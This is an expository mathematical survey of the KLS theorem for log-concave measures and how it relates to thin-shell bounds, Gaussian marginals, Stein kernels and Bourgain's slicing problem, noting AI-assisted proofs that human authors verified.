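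Their proof represents μ as a moment measure. For every isotropic log-concave μ there is a convex function ψ such that ν, the measure with density e^(−ψ), is a probability measure and the map ∇ψ carries ν to μ. If μ has density ρ and is regular enough, the change-of-variables formula becomes a Monge–Ampère equation, that is, an equation for the determinant of the second derivatives of ψ:

ρ(∇ψ(x)) · det ∇²ψ(x) = e^(−ψ(x)).

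For the centred exponential in one dimension, ψ(t) = e^t − t. The central object is the matrix H = ∇²ψ, which varies from point to point. Its mean under ν is the identity matrix, because μ is isotropic. Integration by parts shows that the sum of the ‖x_i‖₋₁² is at most

N = E_ν[Tr H²],

so it is enough to prove N ≤ 2n.

The matrix H also defines a new way to measure lengths on ℝⁿ, called a Hessian metric, in which the squared length of the gradient of u is H⁻¹∇u·∇u. In this metric ν satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant exactly 1, whatever μ and the dimension are. Moment measures are useful here because they turn the problem of the unknown Poincaré constant into the question of how far the Hessian metric is from the ordinary one, which N measures.

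Apply the Poincaré inequality for ν to each entry of H and add the results. Since H has mean Id, the variances add up to N − n. If D denotes the total mean squared gradient of the entries, then

N − n ≤ D.

A second relation comes from differentiating the logarithm of the Monge–Ampère equation twice, multiplying by H, taking the trace and averaging. The result is

N = D + A + Q,

where A contains the second derivatives of the potential of μ and is non-negative because that potential is convex. Both D and Q are weighted sums of squares of the third derivatives of ψ. In coordinates where H is diagonal with entries λ_i, the square of the derivative with indices a, i, j has weight 1/λ_a in D and λ_a/(λ_iλ_j) in Q. The third derivatives don't depend on the order of the indices, so one may average the weights over the three cyclic orders. The difference of the averaged weights is then a positive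 multiple of

(λ_a − λ_i)² + (λ_i − λ_j)² + (λ_j − λ_a)²,

and so Q ≥ D. Chen and Klartag call this elementary identity the main new observation. It gives N ≥ 2D ≥ 2(N − n), which rearranges to N ≤ 2n. For the exponential in one dimension, N = 2, D = Q = 1 and A = 0, so every inequality in the chain is an equality.

GPT-5.6 Pro found this proof. Chen and Klartag had been discussing moment measures in general terms. Chen then prompted the model, referring to an earlier paper by Klartag on the subject and suggesting bootstrapping a bound on the second trace moment, N. Chen and Klartag verified, revised and rewrote the argument to make it more accessible.

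### From |x|² to every quadratic form

The function |x|² is the quadratic form Mx·x with M equal to the identity. Letwin's inequality from *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)* extends the constant 8 to every symmetric matrix M:

Var(MX·X) ≤ 8 · Tr M².

For the exponential product, equality holds for every diagonal M, because the variance of a₁X₁² + … + a_nX_n² is 8 times the sum of the a_i².

Letwin also used moment measures. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro had pointed him to the identity-matrix case of the main estimate, and he noticed that its proof would work for any symmetric matrix. The model also wrote the regularity arguments in his appendix.

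A shorter derivation appears in an appendix by Bizeul (2026), in *Optimal MM*, bounds for convex bodies*. It first extends Chen and Klartag's estimate to measures that are centred but not isotropic. If the covariance matrix is Σ, then H has mean Σ instead of Id, and the same two relations give N ≤ 2 Tr Σ². Now rotate the coordinates so that M is diagonal with entries a_i, and set Y_i = √|a_i| · X_i. The covariance matrix of Y is diagonal with entries |a_i|, so the trace of its square is Tr M². The quadratic form becomes

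MX·X = ±Y₁² ± … ± Y_n²,

where the signs are those of the a_i. The inequality for the variance involves only sums of squares of matrix entries, and changing the sign of a whole row does not affect these. The signs therefore drop out, and the variance is at most 4 · 2 Tr M².

The general quadratic-form inequality contains information that the thin-shell theorem lacks. Chen and Klartag's method shows that the squares of all the third moments E[X_iX_jX_k] add up to at most 4n. That is an average of at most 4 for each of the n values of k, but this bound alone would allow a single direction to account for the whole 4n. The third-moment step of the KLS proof uses the quadratic-form inequality to show that no direction contributes more than 8.

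### Where the proofs of KLS begin

The proofs by Bizeul and colleagues and by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan both start from Letwin's inequality. Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *A note on slicing*, observe that these two proofs and Song and Zhang's all extend the third-moment bound to higher-order cumulants.

This is not circular, because the quadratic-form inequality has its own proof. But deriving the thin-shell theorem from KLS uses a statement stronger than the theorem itself, and gives the constant 100 instead of 8. The induction of Bizeul and colleagues would also work with a universal constant larger than the sharp value 8, but it requires the bound to hold in every direction and every dimension.

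The idea of going from thin shells to KLS is much older than these proofs. Eldan (2012), in *Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog*, proved a partial converse to the one-line implication. Let σ_k² be the largest value of E(|X| − √k)² over isotropic log-concave vectors in dimension k. Then the KLS constant satisfies

ψ_n ≤ C · √(log n · (σ₁²/1 + σ₂²/2 + … + σ_n²/n)).

If the σ_k stay bounded, the sum is of order log n and the bound is C log n.

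The theorem combines two estimates, each of which loses a factor of √(log n). Let κ_n be the largest possible size of the third-moment matrix T_u, with entries E[(X·u)X_iX_j], for a unit vector u. Eldan's stochastic localization gives ψ_n ≤ Cκ_n√(log n). The other estimate bounds κ_n by the thin-shell constants, and a short calculation shows where its logarithm comes from. Suppose the k largest eigenvalues of T_u are positive, and let P be the projection onto the span of their eigenvectors. These eigenvalues sum to E[(X·u)|PX|²], which is at most the standard deviation of |PX|² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since PX is an isotropic log-concave vector in dimension k, the sharp thin-shell theorem bounds that standard deviation by √(8k). The k-th largest eigenvalue is therefore at most √(8/k), and its square is at most 8/k.

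If we add these squares and treat the negative eigenvalues the same way, we get a bound on |T_u|² that grows like log n. In dimension 10,000 it is about 146. The quadratic-form inequality gives a bound of 8 in every dimension, because it applies to the whole matrix at once instead of one projection at a time.

This explains why the 2025 thin-shell theorem did not lead to a better KLS bound by this route. Combining it with Eldan's theorem gives ψ_n ≤ C log n, which is weaker than Klartag's 2023 bound. Letwin's improvement came a year after the thin-shell theorem, when the quadratic-form inequality removed the logarithm from κ_n.

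Eldan also stated his result geometrically. It is enough to consider ellipsoids to bound, up to a factor of √(log n), the surface area of every set that halves an isotropic log-concave measure. Ellipsoids are the sets where a suitably centred positive quadratic form stays below some level. The KLS theorem covers sets of any shape and has no logarithmic factor.

### What KLS adds: the tails of |X|

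A bound on the variance controls typical deviations but says little about rare ones. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sharp thin-shell theorem implies

P(| |X| − √n | ≥ t) ≤ 8/t².

The KLS theorem with the explicit constant 25, applied to the 1-Lipschitz function |x|, implies that |X| differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 6e^(−t/5). Replacing the mean with √n makes almost no difference. The square of the mean is n − Var(|X|), so for n = 10,000 the mean lies between 99.96 and 100.

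The table compares the two bounds for the same n. The bound in the middle column comes from applying Chebyshev's inequality directly to |X|², which avoids some of the loss in passing to |X|.

| Deviation t, n = 10,000 | 8/t² | Chebyshev for \|X\|² | 6e^(−t/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0089 | 0.0031 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.00027 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.000089 | 1.2 × 10^(−8) |

At a deviation of t = 30, the variance bound is still better than the exponential bound. The exponential bound drops below 8/t² at about t = 34 and below the middle column at about t = 40. By t = 100, it is less than 1/7,000 of the middle column.

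Chebyshev's inequality was not the best available tool before October 2026, however. Grigoris Paouris had proved an exponential bound for very large values of |X| in 2006. Adamczak, Latała and colleagues (2012), in *A short proof of Paouris' inequality*, state it as

P(|X| ≥ ct√n) ≤ e^(−t√n) for every t ≥ 1.

They derive it from a comparison of moments. For every p ≥ 1, the p-th moment of |X|, raised to the power 1/p, is at most a constant times the sum of the mean of |X| and the largest corresponding moment of a one-dimensional marginal. The mean is at most √n, and for log-concave measures the marginal term grows at most linearly in p. With p = t√n, both are at most of order t√n, and Markov's inequality gives the result. The theorem doesn't cover deviations that are small compared with √n, so it gives no information about the width of the shell. Its constant c is also unspecified, so we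 can't tell whether the theorem covers |X| = 200 in dimension 10,000.

Guédon and Milman closed part of this gap with a bound of C · exp(−c · min(t, t³/n)) for a deviation of t, which holds at every scale. Their bound matches Paouris's rate once t reaches √n but is weaker below that. In their 2024 survey, Klartag and Lehec proved a concentration estimate for all Lipschitz functions with exponent min(t, t²/(log n)²) and recovered Paouris's theorem from it. Their 2025 thin-shell theorem added a bound of the form C · exp(−c√t), because |X|² is a polynomial and polynomials of log-concave vectors have controlled moments.

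The next table gives the exponents in these bounds for n = 10,000, with all unspecified constants set to 1. It therefore shows only how the bounds scale.

| Source of the bound | Exponent | t = 30 | t = 50 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guédon and Milman | min(t, t³/n) | 2.7 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Klartag and Lehec, 2024 | min(t, t²/(log n)²) | 10.6 | 29.5 | 100 |
| Thin-shell theorem, 2025 | √t | 5.5 | 7.1 | 10 |
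| Letwin, July 2026 | t/(log n)^(1/4) | 17.2 | 28.7 | 57.4 |
| KLS theorem | t | 30 | 50 | 100 |

At t = 100, which equals √n here, two of the older bounds already have the full exponent. The improvement is at smaller deviations and grows slowly with the dimension. If t stays fixed while n tends to infinity, the exponents of Guédon and Milman, the 2024 survey and Letwin all tend to zero. The only older exponent that does not is √t, which KLS replaces by t.

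This matters only for unusually long vectors. For unusually short ones, the thin-shell theorem alone gives a far stronger result, which Brazitikos and Milman (2026), in *Thin-Shell implies small-ball deviation via Gaussian tilts*, proved in August:

P(|X| ≤ ε√n) ≤ exp(−(n/8) · (1 − ε² + ε² log ε²)) for 0 < ε < 1.

They multiply the density of μ by e^(−t|x|²/2), which favours short vectors, and follow the mean of |x|² as t increases. It falls at a rate of half the variance of |x|². Applying the sharp thin-shell bound to the reweighted measures, after normalising them, shows that the mean is still at least ne^(−4t) at time t. Integrating this bound gives

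E e^(−t|X|²/2) ≤ exp(−(n/8) · (1 − e^(−4t))),

and Markov's inequality with the best choice of t completes the proof. For a shortfall of s that is small compared with √n, the bound is close to e^(−s²/4), and the exponential product shows that the constant 1/4 is the best possible. In dimension 10,000, the probability that |X| is at most 70 is below e^(−200), whereas the KLS bound for the same event is about 0.007.

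The exponential rate in Paouris's theorem and in KLS is optimal for very long vectors, up to the constant in the exponent. Under the exponential product, |X| is at least the first coordinate of X, so for t ≥ √n, |X| exceeds √n + t with probability at least e^(−(2t+1)).

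## What does it give for the central limit theorem for convex bodies?

Two theorems here are called central limit theorems. The first is that most one-dimensional marginals of a single log-concave vector X in high dimension n are close to a standard Gaussian. The second gives the rate at which the sum of N independent copies of X, divided by √N, approaches an n-dimensional Gaussian as N grows.

The KLS theorem implies versions of both, but in most cases a thin-shell estimate, or its extension to quadratic forms, now gives a rate at least as good. The clearest exception is a bound for sums that is uniform over all rectangles.

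### Why a random marginal is nearly Gaussian

Let x be a fixed point with |x| = √n, and let θ be a uniformly random unit vector. By symmetry, x·θ has the same distribution as √n times the first coordinate of θ, which has density proportional to (1 − u²)^((n−3)/2). The density of x·θ at t is therefore proportional to (1 − t²/n)^((n−3)/2), which tends to e^(−t²/2) as n grows. So the projection of a fixed vector of length √n onto a random direction is nearly Gaussian for large n, even though the argument involves no sum of independent variables.

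Now let X be random too. Given X, the variable X·θ is nearly Gaussian with variance |X|²/n. Over all X, it is therefore nearly a mixture of Gaussians, and the mixture is close to a standard Gaussian only if |X|²/n is nearly always close to 1, which is the thin-shell property. Without this property, the marginals can be far from Gaussian. In the previous section's example of a Gaussian vector multiplied by 0 or √2, every marginal equals 0 with probability 1/2.

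This argument averages over θ, but the theorem is about fixed directions. To see how much P(X·θ ≤ t) varies with θ, let X′ be an independent copy of X. The square of this probability is the chance that X·θ and X′·θ are both at most t. For an isotropic vector, E(X·X′)² = n, while |X||X′| is close to n, so the cosine of the angle between X and X′ is typically of order 1/√n. Since the two vectors are almost perpendicular, X·θ and X′·θ are almost independent Gaussians for a random θ. The average over θ of the squared probability is then close to the square of the average probability, so the probability barely depends on θ.

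Klartag and Lehec trace the equivalence between thin shells and Gaussian marginals to Sudakov and to Diaconis and Freedman. This equivalence does not depend on convexity. According to Lee and Vempala, Brehm and Voigt asked whether convex sets have nearly Gaussian marginals, as the cube does. The difficulty was to show that convexity implies a thin shell.

### Most directions, but not all

In every dimension, the marginal of the isotropic cube along a coordinate axis is uniform on [−√3, √3]. Its Kolmogorov distance from the standard Gaussian, meaning the largest difference between their distribution functions, is about 0.057, so no central limit theorem can hold for all directions.

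*Revisiting the Bobkov-Chistyakov-Götze theorem on approximately Gaussian marginals* (Klartag, 2026) recalls Klartag's earlier result on which directions are bad when changing the sign of any coordinate leaves the distribution unchanged, as it does for the cube. The Kolmogorov distance in direction θ is then at most a constant times θ₁⁴ + … + θ_n⁴. This sum is 1 on an axis and 1/2 for (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, but it averages 3/(n+2) over all directions.

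For the cube, the Edgeworth expansion (a refinement of the classical central limit theorem) gives a distance from the normal distribution of about 0.0275 times the sum of the fourth powers of the direction's coordinates, when that sum is small. In dimension 1,000, this distance is about 0.00008 for a typical direction. The directions with a large distance have a few dominant coordinates, and they are rare. In the same dimension, fewer than one unit vector in 10^59 has a coordinate of size 1/2 or more.

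### From Klartag's theorem to the rate 1/n

Klartag proved the general theorem in 2007, in *A Central Limit Theorem for Convex Sets*. There are numbers c_n tending to zero such that, for every isotropic log-concave X in ℝⁿ, all but a proportion c_n of directions give a marginal within c_n of the standard Gaussian in total variation. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws assign to the same set, so it is at least as large as the Kolmogorov distance. In that paper c_n decreased only logarithmically in n, and *Power-law estimates for the central limit theorem for convex sets* improved this to a negative power of n.

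Better thin-shell estimates then gave better rates automatically. Let σ_n be the largest root-mean-square difference between |X| and √n. Jiang, Lee and Vempala (2019), in *A Generalized Central Limit Conjecture for Convex Bodies*, give the relation

c_n ≤ C · σ_n · (log n)/√n.

In 2019 the best bound on σ_n was of order n^(1/4), so c_n was of order n^(−1/4) log n. The thin-shell theorem of 2025 bounds σ_n by a constant, so c_n is now of order (log n)/√n.

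The true rate is faster. In the classical theorem for sums of n independent terms, the error is usually of order 1/√n because the sum retains some skewness. For the exponential product, the third moment of the marginal in direction θ is 2(θ₁³ + … + θ_n³). Along the main diagonal this equals 2/√n, or 0.063 in dimension 1,000. In a random direction the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Hu (2026) computes the mean square of θ₁³ + … + θ_n³ as 15/((n+2)(n+4)) in *The Optimal Rate in the Averaged Random-Marginal Central Limit Theorem*, which makes the typical third moment about 0.0077 in dimension 1,000.

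A similar cancellation reduces the effect of the varying length |X|. The variance |X|²/n of the mixed Gaussians has mean 1, so its fluctuations have no first-order effect. The second-order effect is proportional to Var(|X|²)/n², which is at most 8/n by the sharp thin-shell bound.

Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, whose work includes *Poincaré Inequalities and Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums*, were the first to get close to 1/n for dependent coordinates in general. Hu summarises two of their bounds, in which F_θ is the distribution function of X·θ and Φ is that of the standard Gaussian.

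- Suppose that X has the same law as −X and that Var(MX·X) ≤ Λ|M|² for every symmetric matrix M. Then the Kolmogorov distance, averaged over θ, is at most CΛ(log n)/n.
- Without symmetry, a Poincaré inequality gives an average of at most C · C_P²/n² for ∫(F_θ − Φ)² dt.

Letwin's quadratic-form inequality gives the first hypothesis with Λ = 8. The KLS theorem improves the second bound by removing the extra factor of log n that Letwin's July 2026 bound on C_P left on the right-hand side.

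Two 2026 papers obtained the rate 1/n without using KLS. Hu proved that the average of the distance W₁ over all directions is at most C/n. For laws on the line, W₁ is the area between their distribution functions. By Markov's inequality, the distance is then at most C/(δn) for all but a proportion δ of directions. The exponential product gives a lower bound of the same order. Hu's proof needs the quadratic-form inequality for all matrices, and he notes that the thin-shell estimate alone would not be enough.

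The main theorem of Klartag's October paper bounds the root-mean-square Kolmogorov distance over all directions by C/n, and the cube shows that this order is optimal.

1. Let ν be the law of X minus the standard Gaussian law. The average over θ of ∫(F_θ − Φ)² dt equals, up to a factor of at most 1, minus the double integral of |x − y|/√(2n) with respect to ν in both variables.
2. Expand |x − y|/√(2n) in powers of u = |x − y|²/(2n) − 1. Since X and the Gaussian have the same mean and covariance, ν integrates every polynomial of degree at most 2 to zero. The terms in 1, u and u² contain only monomials with degree at most 2 in x or in y, so they all vanish.
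3. The term in u³ involves only third moments of X. With the sharp bounds of Chen and Klartag, it contributes at most 1/n².
4. For the remainder, take two independent copies X and X′. Then u = |Z|²/n − 1, where Z = (X − X′)/√2 is again isotropic and log-concave. By the thin-shell theorem u is of order 1/√n, so u⁴ is of order 1/n².

The same expansion with 1/|x − y| instead of |x − y| bounds the squared difference of the densities, also by C/n². These two bounds together control the largest value of |F_θ − Φ|. Klartag credits ChatGPT with most of the proofs, which simplify the arguments of Bobkov and colleagues. He says his own part was to propose the project, check the proofs and simplify them further.

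The density estimate also improves the rate in total variation. Both densities have exponential tails, so they have mass less than 1/n outside an interval of length C log n. Inside the interval, a mean-square difference of C/n gives a total variation distance of order √(log n)/n by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

| Distance to the Gaussian | Order for most directions | Source | Main input |
|---|---|---|---|
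| Total variation | (log n)/√n | Jiang and colleagues | Thin shell |
| Kolmogorov, symmetric laws | (log n)/n | Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze | Quadratic-form inequality |
| Root of ∫(F_θ − Φ)² dt | 1/n | Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze | KLS |
| W₁ | 1/n | Hu | Quadratic-form inequality |
| Kolmogorov | 1/n | Klartag | Thin shell and third moments |
| Total variation | √(log n)/n | Klartag's density bound | Thin shell and third moments |

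Only one row of the table uses KLS, and Klartag's proof gives the same rate without it. So the KLS theorem doesn't improve any of the best known rates for one-dimensional marginals. The rates for W₁ and the Kolmogorov distance are already optimal up to constants.

### Marginals of higher dimension

A k-dimensional marginal is the law of the projection of X onto a k-dimensional subspace. Klartag's power-law estimates cover these as well, and in 2008 Eldan and Klartag proved a pointwise version. As *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) states it, every isotropic log-concave X in ℝⁿ has a marginal of some dimension k ≥ n^η whose density p satisfies

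|p(x) − q(x)| ≤ (C/k) · q(x) whenever |x| ≤ k,

where q is the standard Gaussian density and η > 0 is a universal constant. Most of the Gaussian mass lies at a distance of about √k from the origin, so the ball of radius k contains nearly all of it. Total variation only compares probabilities, but this estimate bounds the relative error even at points where both densities are tiny.

*Approximate independence of typical marginals of high-dimensional probability measures* (2026) proves a related theorem in which k can also grow like a power of n. The main tool is an entropy inequality for strongly log-concave measures.

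How large k can be is a separate question. For the exponential product and a random k-dimensional subspace, the squares of all third moments of the marginal add up to an average of

4k(k+2)(k+4)/((n+2)(n+4)),

which is about 4k³/n² when k is large. This reaches order 1 when k is of order n^(2/3), or about 10,000 when n is a million. A good approximation in total variation is therefore not to be expected much beyond that dimension. The theorem of 2008 does not depend on KLS, and nobody seems to have used KLS to get a larger η.

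### Sums of independent copies

For the second theorem, let X₁, …, X_N be independent copies of an isotropic log-concave vector X in ℝⁿ, and set S = (X₁ + … + X_N)/√N. For fixed n, S converges in distribution to a standard Gaussian vector as N → ∞, by the classical central limit theorem. The second theorem concerns how large N must be for S to be close to Gaussian when n is also large.

The usual measure of error is the Wasserstein distance W₂. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance achievable by pairing random points from one law with random points from the other.

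A convenient way to bound it is through Stein kernels. For a standard Gaussian vector G, integration by parts gives E[G·φ(G)] = E[div φ(G)] for every smooth vector field φ, and no other law has this property. A Stein kernel of X is a matrix-valued function τ that corrects the formula for X:

E[X·φ(X)] = E⟨τ(X), ∇φ(X)⟩,

where the bracket is the sum of the entrywise products. The identity matrix is a Stein kernel only for the Gaussian. The Stein discrepancy of X, squared, is the smallest possible value of E|τ(X) − Id|², so it measures how far X is from satisfying the Gaussian formula.

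In one dimension, an explicit kernel is τ(x) = (1/p(x)) ∫ y p(y) dy, where the integral runs from x to infinity. The squared discrepancy is 1 for the centred exponential, where τ(x) = x + 1, and 1/5 for the uniform law on [−√3, √3], where τ(x) = (3 − x²)/2.

*Existence of Stein Kernels under a Spectral Gap, and Discrepancy Bounds* (Courtade, Fathi and Pananjady, 2017) showed that, in any dimension, a Poincaré inequality guarantees that a Stein kernel exists and bounds its size.

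1. Among vector fields g with mean zero, minimise ½E|∇g(X)|² − E[X·g(X)]. At the minimum, τ = ∇g is a Stein kernel.
2. Put φ = g in the defining formula. By the Cauchy–Schwarz and Poincaré inequalities, E|τ|² = E[X·g(X)] ≤ √n · √(C_P · E|τ|²), so E|τ|² ≤ C_P · n.
3. Linear choices of φ show that the mean of τ is the identity. Hence E|τ − Id|² = E|τ|² − n ≤ (C_P − 1)n.
4. The average of τ(X₁), …, τ(X_N), conditioned on the value of S, is a Stein kernel for S. The N deviations from the identity are independent and have mean zero, so averaging divides the expected squared error by N.

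By a theorem of Ledoux, Nourdin and Peccati, W₂² is at most the squared discrepancy. The result is

W₂²(S, G) ≤ (C_P − 1) · n/N.

This is the paper's statement, where d is the dimension and n is the number of summands. It requires a Poincaré inequality but not log-concavity.

With C_P ≤ 25 from Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, the right-hand side is 24n/N. For n = 100 and N = 10,000 it equals 0.24, so W₂ is at most 0.49. A standard Gaussian vector in dimension 100 has length about 10, so the root-mean-square distance that the optimal pairing moves points is at most about 5 per cent of that length.

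The formula is informative even for N = 1 if C_P is close to 1. For the isotropic ball, C_P is about 1 + 1/(n+2), so the distance between the uniform law on that ball and the standard Gaussian is at most about 1 in every dimension.

### Does the rate for sums need KLS?

Before 2025, a central limit theorem with a uniform W₂ rate for all log-concave vectors seemed closely tied to the KLS conjecture. The reason, which *A CLT in Stein's distance for generalized Wishart matrices* (2020) pointed out, was that the best known rates depended on the Poincaré constant.

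The thin-shell theorem turns out to contain enough information. In step 2 above, E|τ|² is exactly the sum of the numbers ‖x_i‖₋₁² from the previous section, which measure the cost of tilting μ slightly in each coordinate direction. The KLS theorem bounds every one of these numbers by 25, but the argument needs only their sum. Klartag and Lehec bounded the sum by Cn in July 2025, and Chen and Klartag lowered the bound to the sharp value 2n a year later. Putting 2n into step 3 gives

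W₂²(S, G) ≤ n/N.

In the example this is 0.01 instead of 0.24, and W₂ is at most 0.1. The general rate therefore does not require KLS, and the proof without it gives an explicit constant 24 times smaller.

The bound can't be improved much. Emmanuel Rio proved that in dimension one, √N · W₂ tends to |E X³|/3. The squared distance adds over independent coordinates, so for the exponential product N · W₂² tends to 4n/9. The best constant in front of n/N is therefore between 4/9 and 1. In the example, W₂ is about 0.067 for the exponential product.

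One can't reverse the argument to recover KLS from this rate. Courtade and colleagues note that, for log-concave measures, C_P is at most a constant times the sum of 1 and the squared discrepancy. But the squared discrepancy can be as large as n, as it is for the exponential product, so the bound gives only C_P ≤ Cn.

KLS does improve a different rate for sums. When n is larger than N, the W₂ bound says little about an event such as "every coordinate of S is below 4", which depends on the largest of n coordinates. Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once need the probabilities of such events. *Sharp High-dimensional Central Limit Theorems for Log-concave Distributions* (2022) compares S with a Gaussian uniformly over all rectangles, meaning products of n intervals. In the notation used here, the error is at most

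C · √((log(nN))^a / N)

for some constant a, even if the covariance matrix is degenerate. The dimension enters only through its logarithm, so n may be far larger than N.

The finer form of this bound contains a quantity that was expected to be bounded under the KLS conjecture. If that quantity is bounded, the dependence on both n and N is optimal, as long as log N is at most a constant times log n. The October proofs imply that it is bounded, so the optimal dependence is now proved in this range.

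### Inner products of two random vectors

In the first central limit theorem, θ is uniform on the sphere. Jiang and colleagues asked what happens if another log-concave vector picks the direction. Let X and Y be independent isotropic log-concave vectors in ℝⁿ, possibly with different laws. Their inner product X·Y has mean 0 and variance n. The generalised central limit conjecture of 2019 states that

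W₂(X·Y, N(0, n)) ≤ C

for a universal constant C, where N(0, n) is the Gaussian law with variance n. At the time, the best bound was the trivial one, of order √n.

Third moments link the central limit theorem to KLS. If X and Y have the same law, E(X·Y)³ is the sum of the squares of all the third moments E[X_iX_jX_k]. A Gaussian has third moment zero, so this sum must be small if X·Y is close to Gaussian. Jiang and colleagues showed that, up to logarithmic factors, ψ_n² is at most the largest possible value of E(X·Y)³/n. Eldan's earlier inequality of this kind used the third moments in the worst direction, while theirs needs only an average over directions. Conversely, they derived the Gaussian approximation from a KLS bound by coupling X·Y with a Brownian motion.

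For any ε between 0 and 1/2, a bound of order n^(1/2−ε) on the W₂ distance and a bound of order n^(1/4−ε/2) on ψ_n imply each other, up to a factor n^δ with δ > 0 arbitrarily small. Both bounds must hold for all isotropic log-concave measures, because a good approximation for one measure gives no information about that measure's own Poincaré constant.

This route loses a factor of n^δ in each direction. From the full conjecture it gives only ψ_n ≤ C_δ · n^δ, which Chen had already proved by 2021. From the KLS theorem it gives only W₂ ≤ C_δ · n^δ, which is weaker than the conjecture.

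A month before the proof of KLS, Liu (2026), in *Stein Kernels and Normal Approximation for Log-Concave Bilinear Forms*, settled the conjecture by a different route, with the explicit bound

W₂²(X·Y, N(0, n)) ≤ 20.

He starts from a Stein kernel τ for Y that Fathi constructed from the moment measures of Cordero-Erausquin and Klartag. The same construction underlies the sharp thin-shell bound. The average of Q = τ(Y)X·X, given the value of X·Y, is then a Stein kernel for X·Y. This kernel has mean n, and a Gaussian with variance n has the constant n as its kernel, so how close X·Y is to Gaussian depends on how much Q varies. Two sources contribute to that variation.

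- For fixed Y, Q is a quadratic form in X. By Letwin's inequality its variance is at most 8|τ(Y)|², which is at most 16n on average.
- The mean of Q for fixed Y is the trace of τ(Y). Liu integrates by parts three times to show that the variance of this trace is at most 4n.

Together they give Var(Q) ≤ 20n, and dividing by n, the variance of X·Y, gives the bound of 20. In dimension 10,000, where X·Y has standard deviation 100, its W₂ distance from a Gaussian is therefore at most 4.5. The distance does not tend to zero in general. For example, if X and Y are both exponential products, X·Y is a sum of n independent terms with third moment 4, and by Rio's theorem the distance tends to 4/3.

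Liu also treats BX·Y for any nonzero matrix B, normalised to have variance 1. The squared distance is at most 20/r, where r measures how evenly the singular values of B are spread. If B projects onto k coordinates, r equals k. The bound is useless for k = 1, as it should be, because the product X₁Y₁ of two independent variables is in general far from Gaussian, however large n is.

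## How is it related to the solution of Bourgain's slicing problem?

The KLS theorem implies a positive answer to the slicing problem, but Klartag and Lehec had already proved this in December 2024, 22 months before the KLS proof. The theorem also does not improve the numerical bounds on the isotropic constant L_K. With C_P ≤ 25, the classical derivation through entropy gives a bound of about 10^15, whereas direct arguments now give less than 0.5.

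### Sections and the isotropic constant

Bourgain asked whether every convex body of volume one has a hyperplane section of area at least a universal constant c > 0. The isotropic constant restates the question without mentioning sections. For an n-dimensional convex body K in any position, isotropic or not, it is

L_K = det(Cov(K))^(1/(2n)) / |K|^(1/n),

where |K| is the volume and Cov(K) is the covariance matrix of a uniformly random point. Invertible affine maps do not change L_K, and in isotropic position it equals |K|^(−1/n).

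To see the connection with slices, let K have volume one. The variances along its principal axes have geometric mean L_K², so the standard deviation σ in some direction is at most L_K. The marginal density in that direction gives the area of each perpendicular slice. A density that never exceeds M has variance at least 1/(12M²), so some slice has area at least 1/(√12 σ), which is at least 1/(√12 L_K), or about 0.289/L_K.

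A log-concave density with standard deviation σ never exceeds 1/σ. So if a convex body K has volume one and the same standard deviation L_K in every direction, no slice of it has area above 1/L_K. Bodies with arbitrarily large L_K would therefore be counterexamples, and Bourgain's question is equivalent to asking whether L_K has a universal upper bound. *Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound* notes that the areas of any two slices of K through its centre agree within a factor of √6, so the choice of direction makes little difference.

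L_K is small for familiar bodies. As the dimension grows, it tends to 1/√(2πe), about 0.242, for the ball and to 1/e, about 0.368, for the simplex. For the cube it equals 1/√12, about 0.289, in every dimension. The ball has the smallest value in each dimension, so only the upper bound was open.

### From thin shells to slicing

Eldan and Klartag used exponential tilts to prove that the thin-shell statement implies slicing. The short version of the argument below uses the sharp thin-shell bound Var(|X|²) ≤ 8n.

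Let K be isotropic, let μ be its uniform measure, and let Λ(z) be the logarithm of ∫ e^(z·x) dμ(x), as before. The gradient ∇Λ(z) is the mean of the tilted measure μ_z. It maps the whole space one-to-one onto the interior of K, and its derivative is the covariance matrix A(z) of μ_z. Changing variables gives

|K| = ∫ det A(z) dz.

The determinant is 1 at z = 0. If it stays above c^n on a region of volume at least c^n, then |K| ≥ c^(2n), and L_K is bounded.

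The thin-shell theorem limits how fast the determinant can fall. Let Y be a random point drawn from μ_z after an affine map has made μ_z isotropic. As z moves in the direction u, log det A(z) changes at the rate E[(Y·v)|Y|²], where v = A(z)^(1/2)u. The thin-shell theorem and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bound this rate by √(8n) · |v|. Along the segment from 0 to z, the lengths |v| integrate to at most √Λ(2z), because Λ is convex and non-negative. So if Λ(2z) ≤ n, log det A falls by at most √8 · n between 0 and z.

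It remains to find enough points with Λ(2z) ≤ n. The polar body K° consists of all y with x·y ≤ 1 for every x in K. If z lies in (n/2)K°, then 2z·x ≤ n throughout K, so Λ(2z) ≤ n. Hence

|K| ≥ e^(−√8 n) · (n/2)^n · |K°|.

We multiply both sides by |K|. By the reverse Santaló inequality of Bourgain and Vitali Milman, |K| · |K°| is at least (c/n)^n, so the powers of n cancel and |K|² is at least c^n for another universal constant c. With the best possible constant in that inequality, the bound on L_K is about 2.1 in high dimensions.

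Before 2025, the best known bound on the width of the shell, σ_n, grew with the dimension n. Using a smaller region, where Λ(2z) is at most n/σ_n², still gives L_K ≤ Cσ_n. Since σ_n is at most a constant times the KLS constant ψ_n, every bound on ψ_n also gave a bound on L_K.

### From KLS to slicing by entropy jumps

A more direct route from KLS avoids polar bodies. The differential entropy of a random vector X with density f is Ent(X) = −E log f(X). If X is uniform on K, then Ent(X) = log |K|, so L_K = e^(−Ent(X)/n) when K is in isotropic position. Among random vectors whose covariance matrix is the identity, the standard Gaussian G has the largest entropy, (n/2) log(2πe). By the slicing theorem, the entropy of a uniform random point in an isotropic convex body is below this maximum by at most a constant times n.

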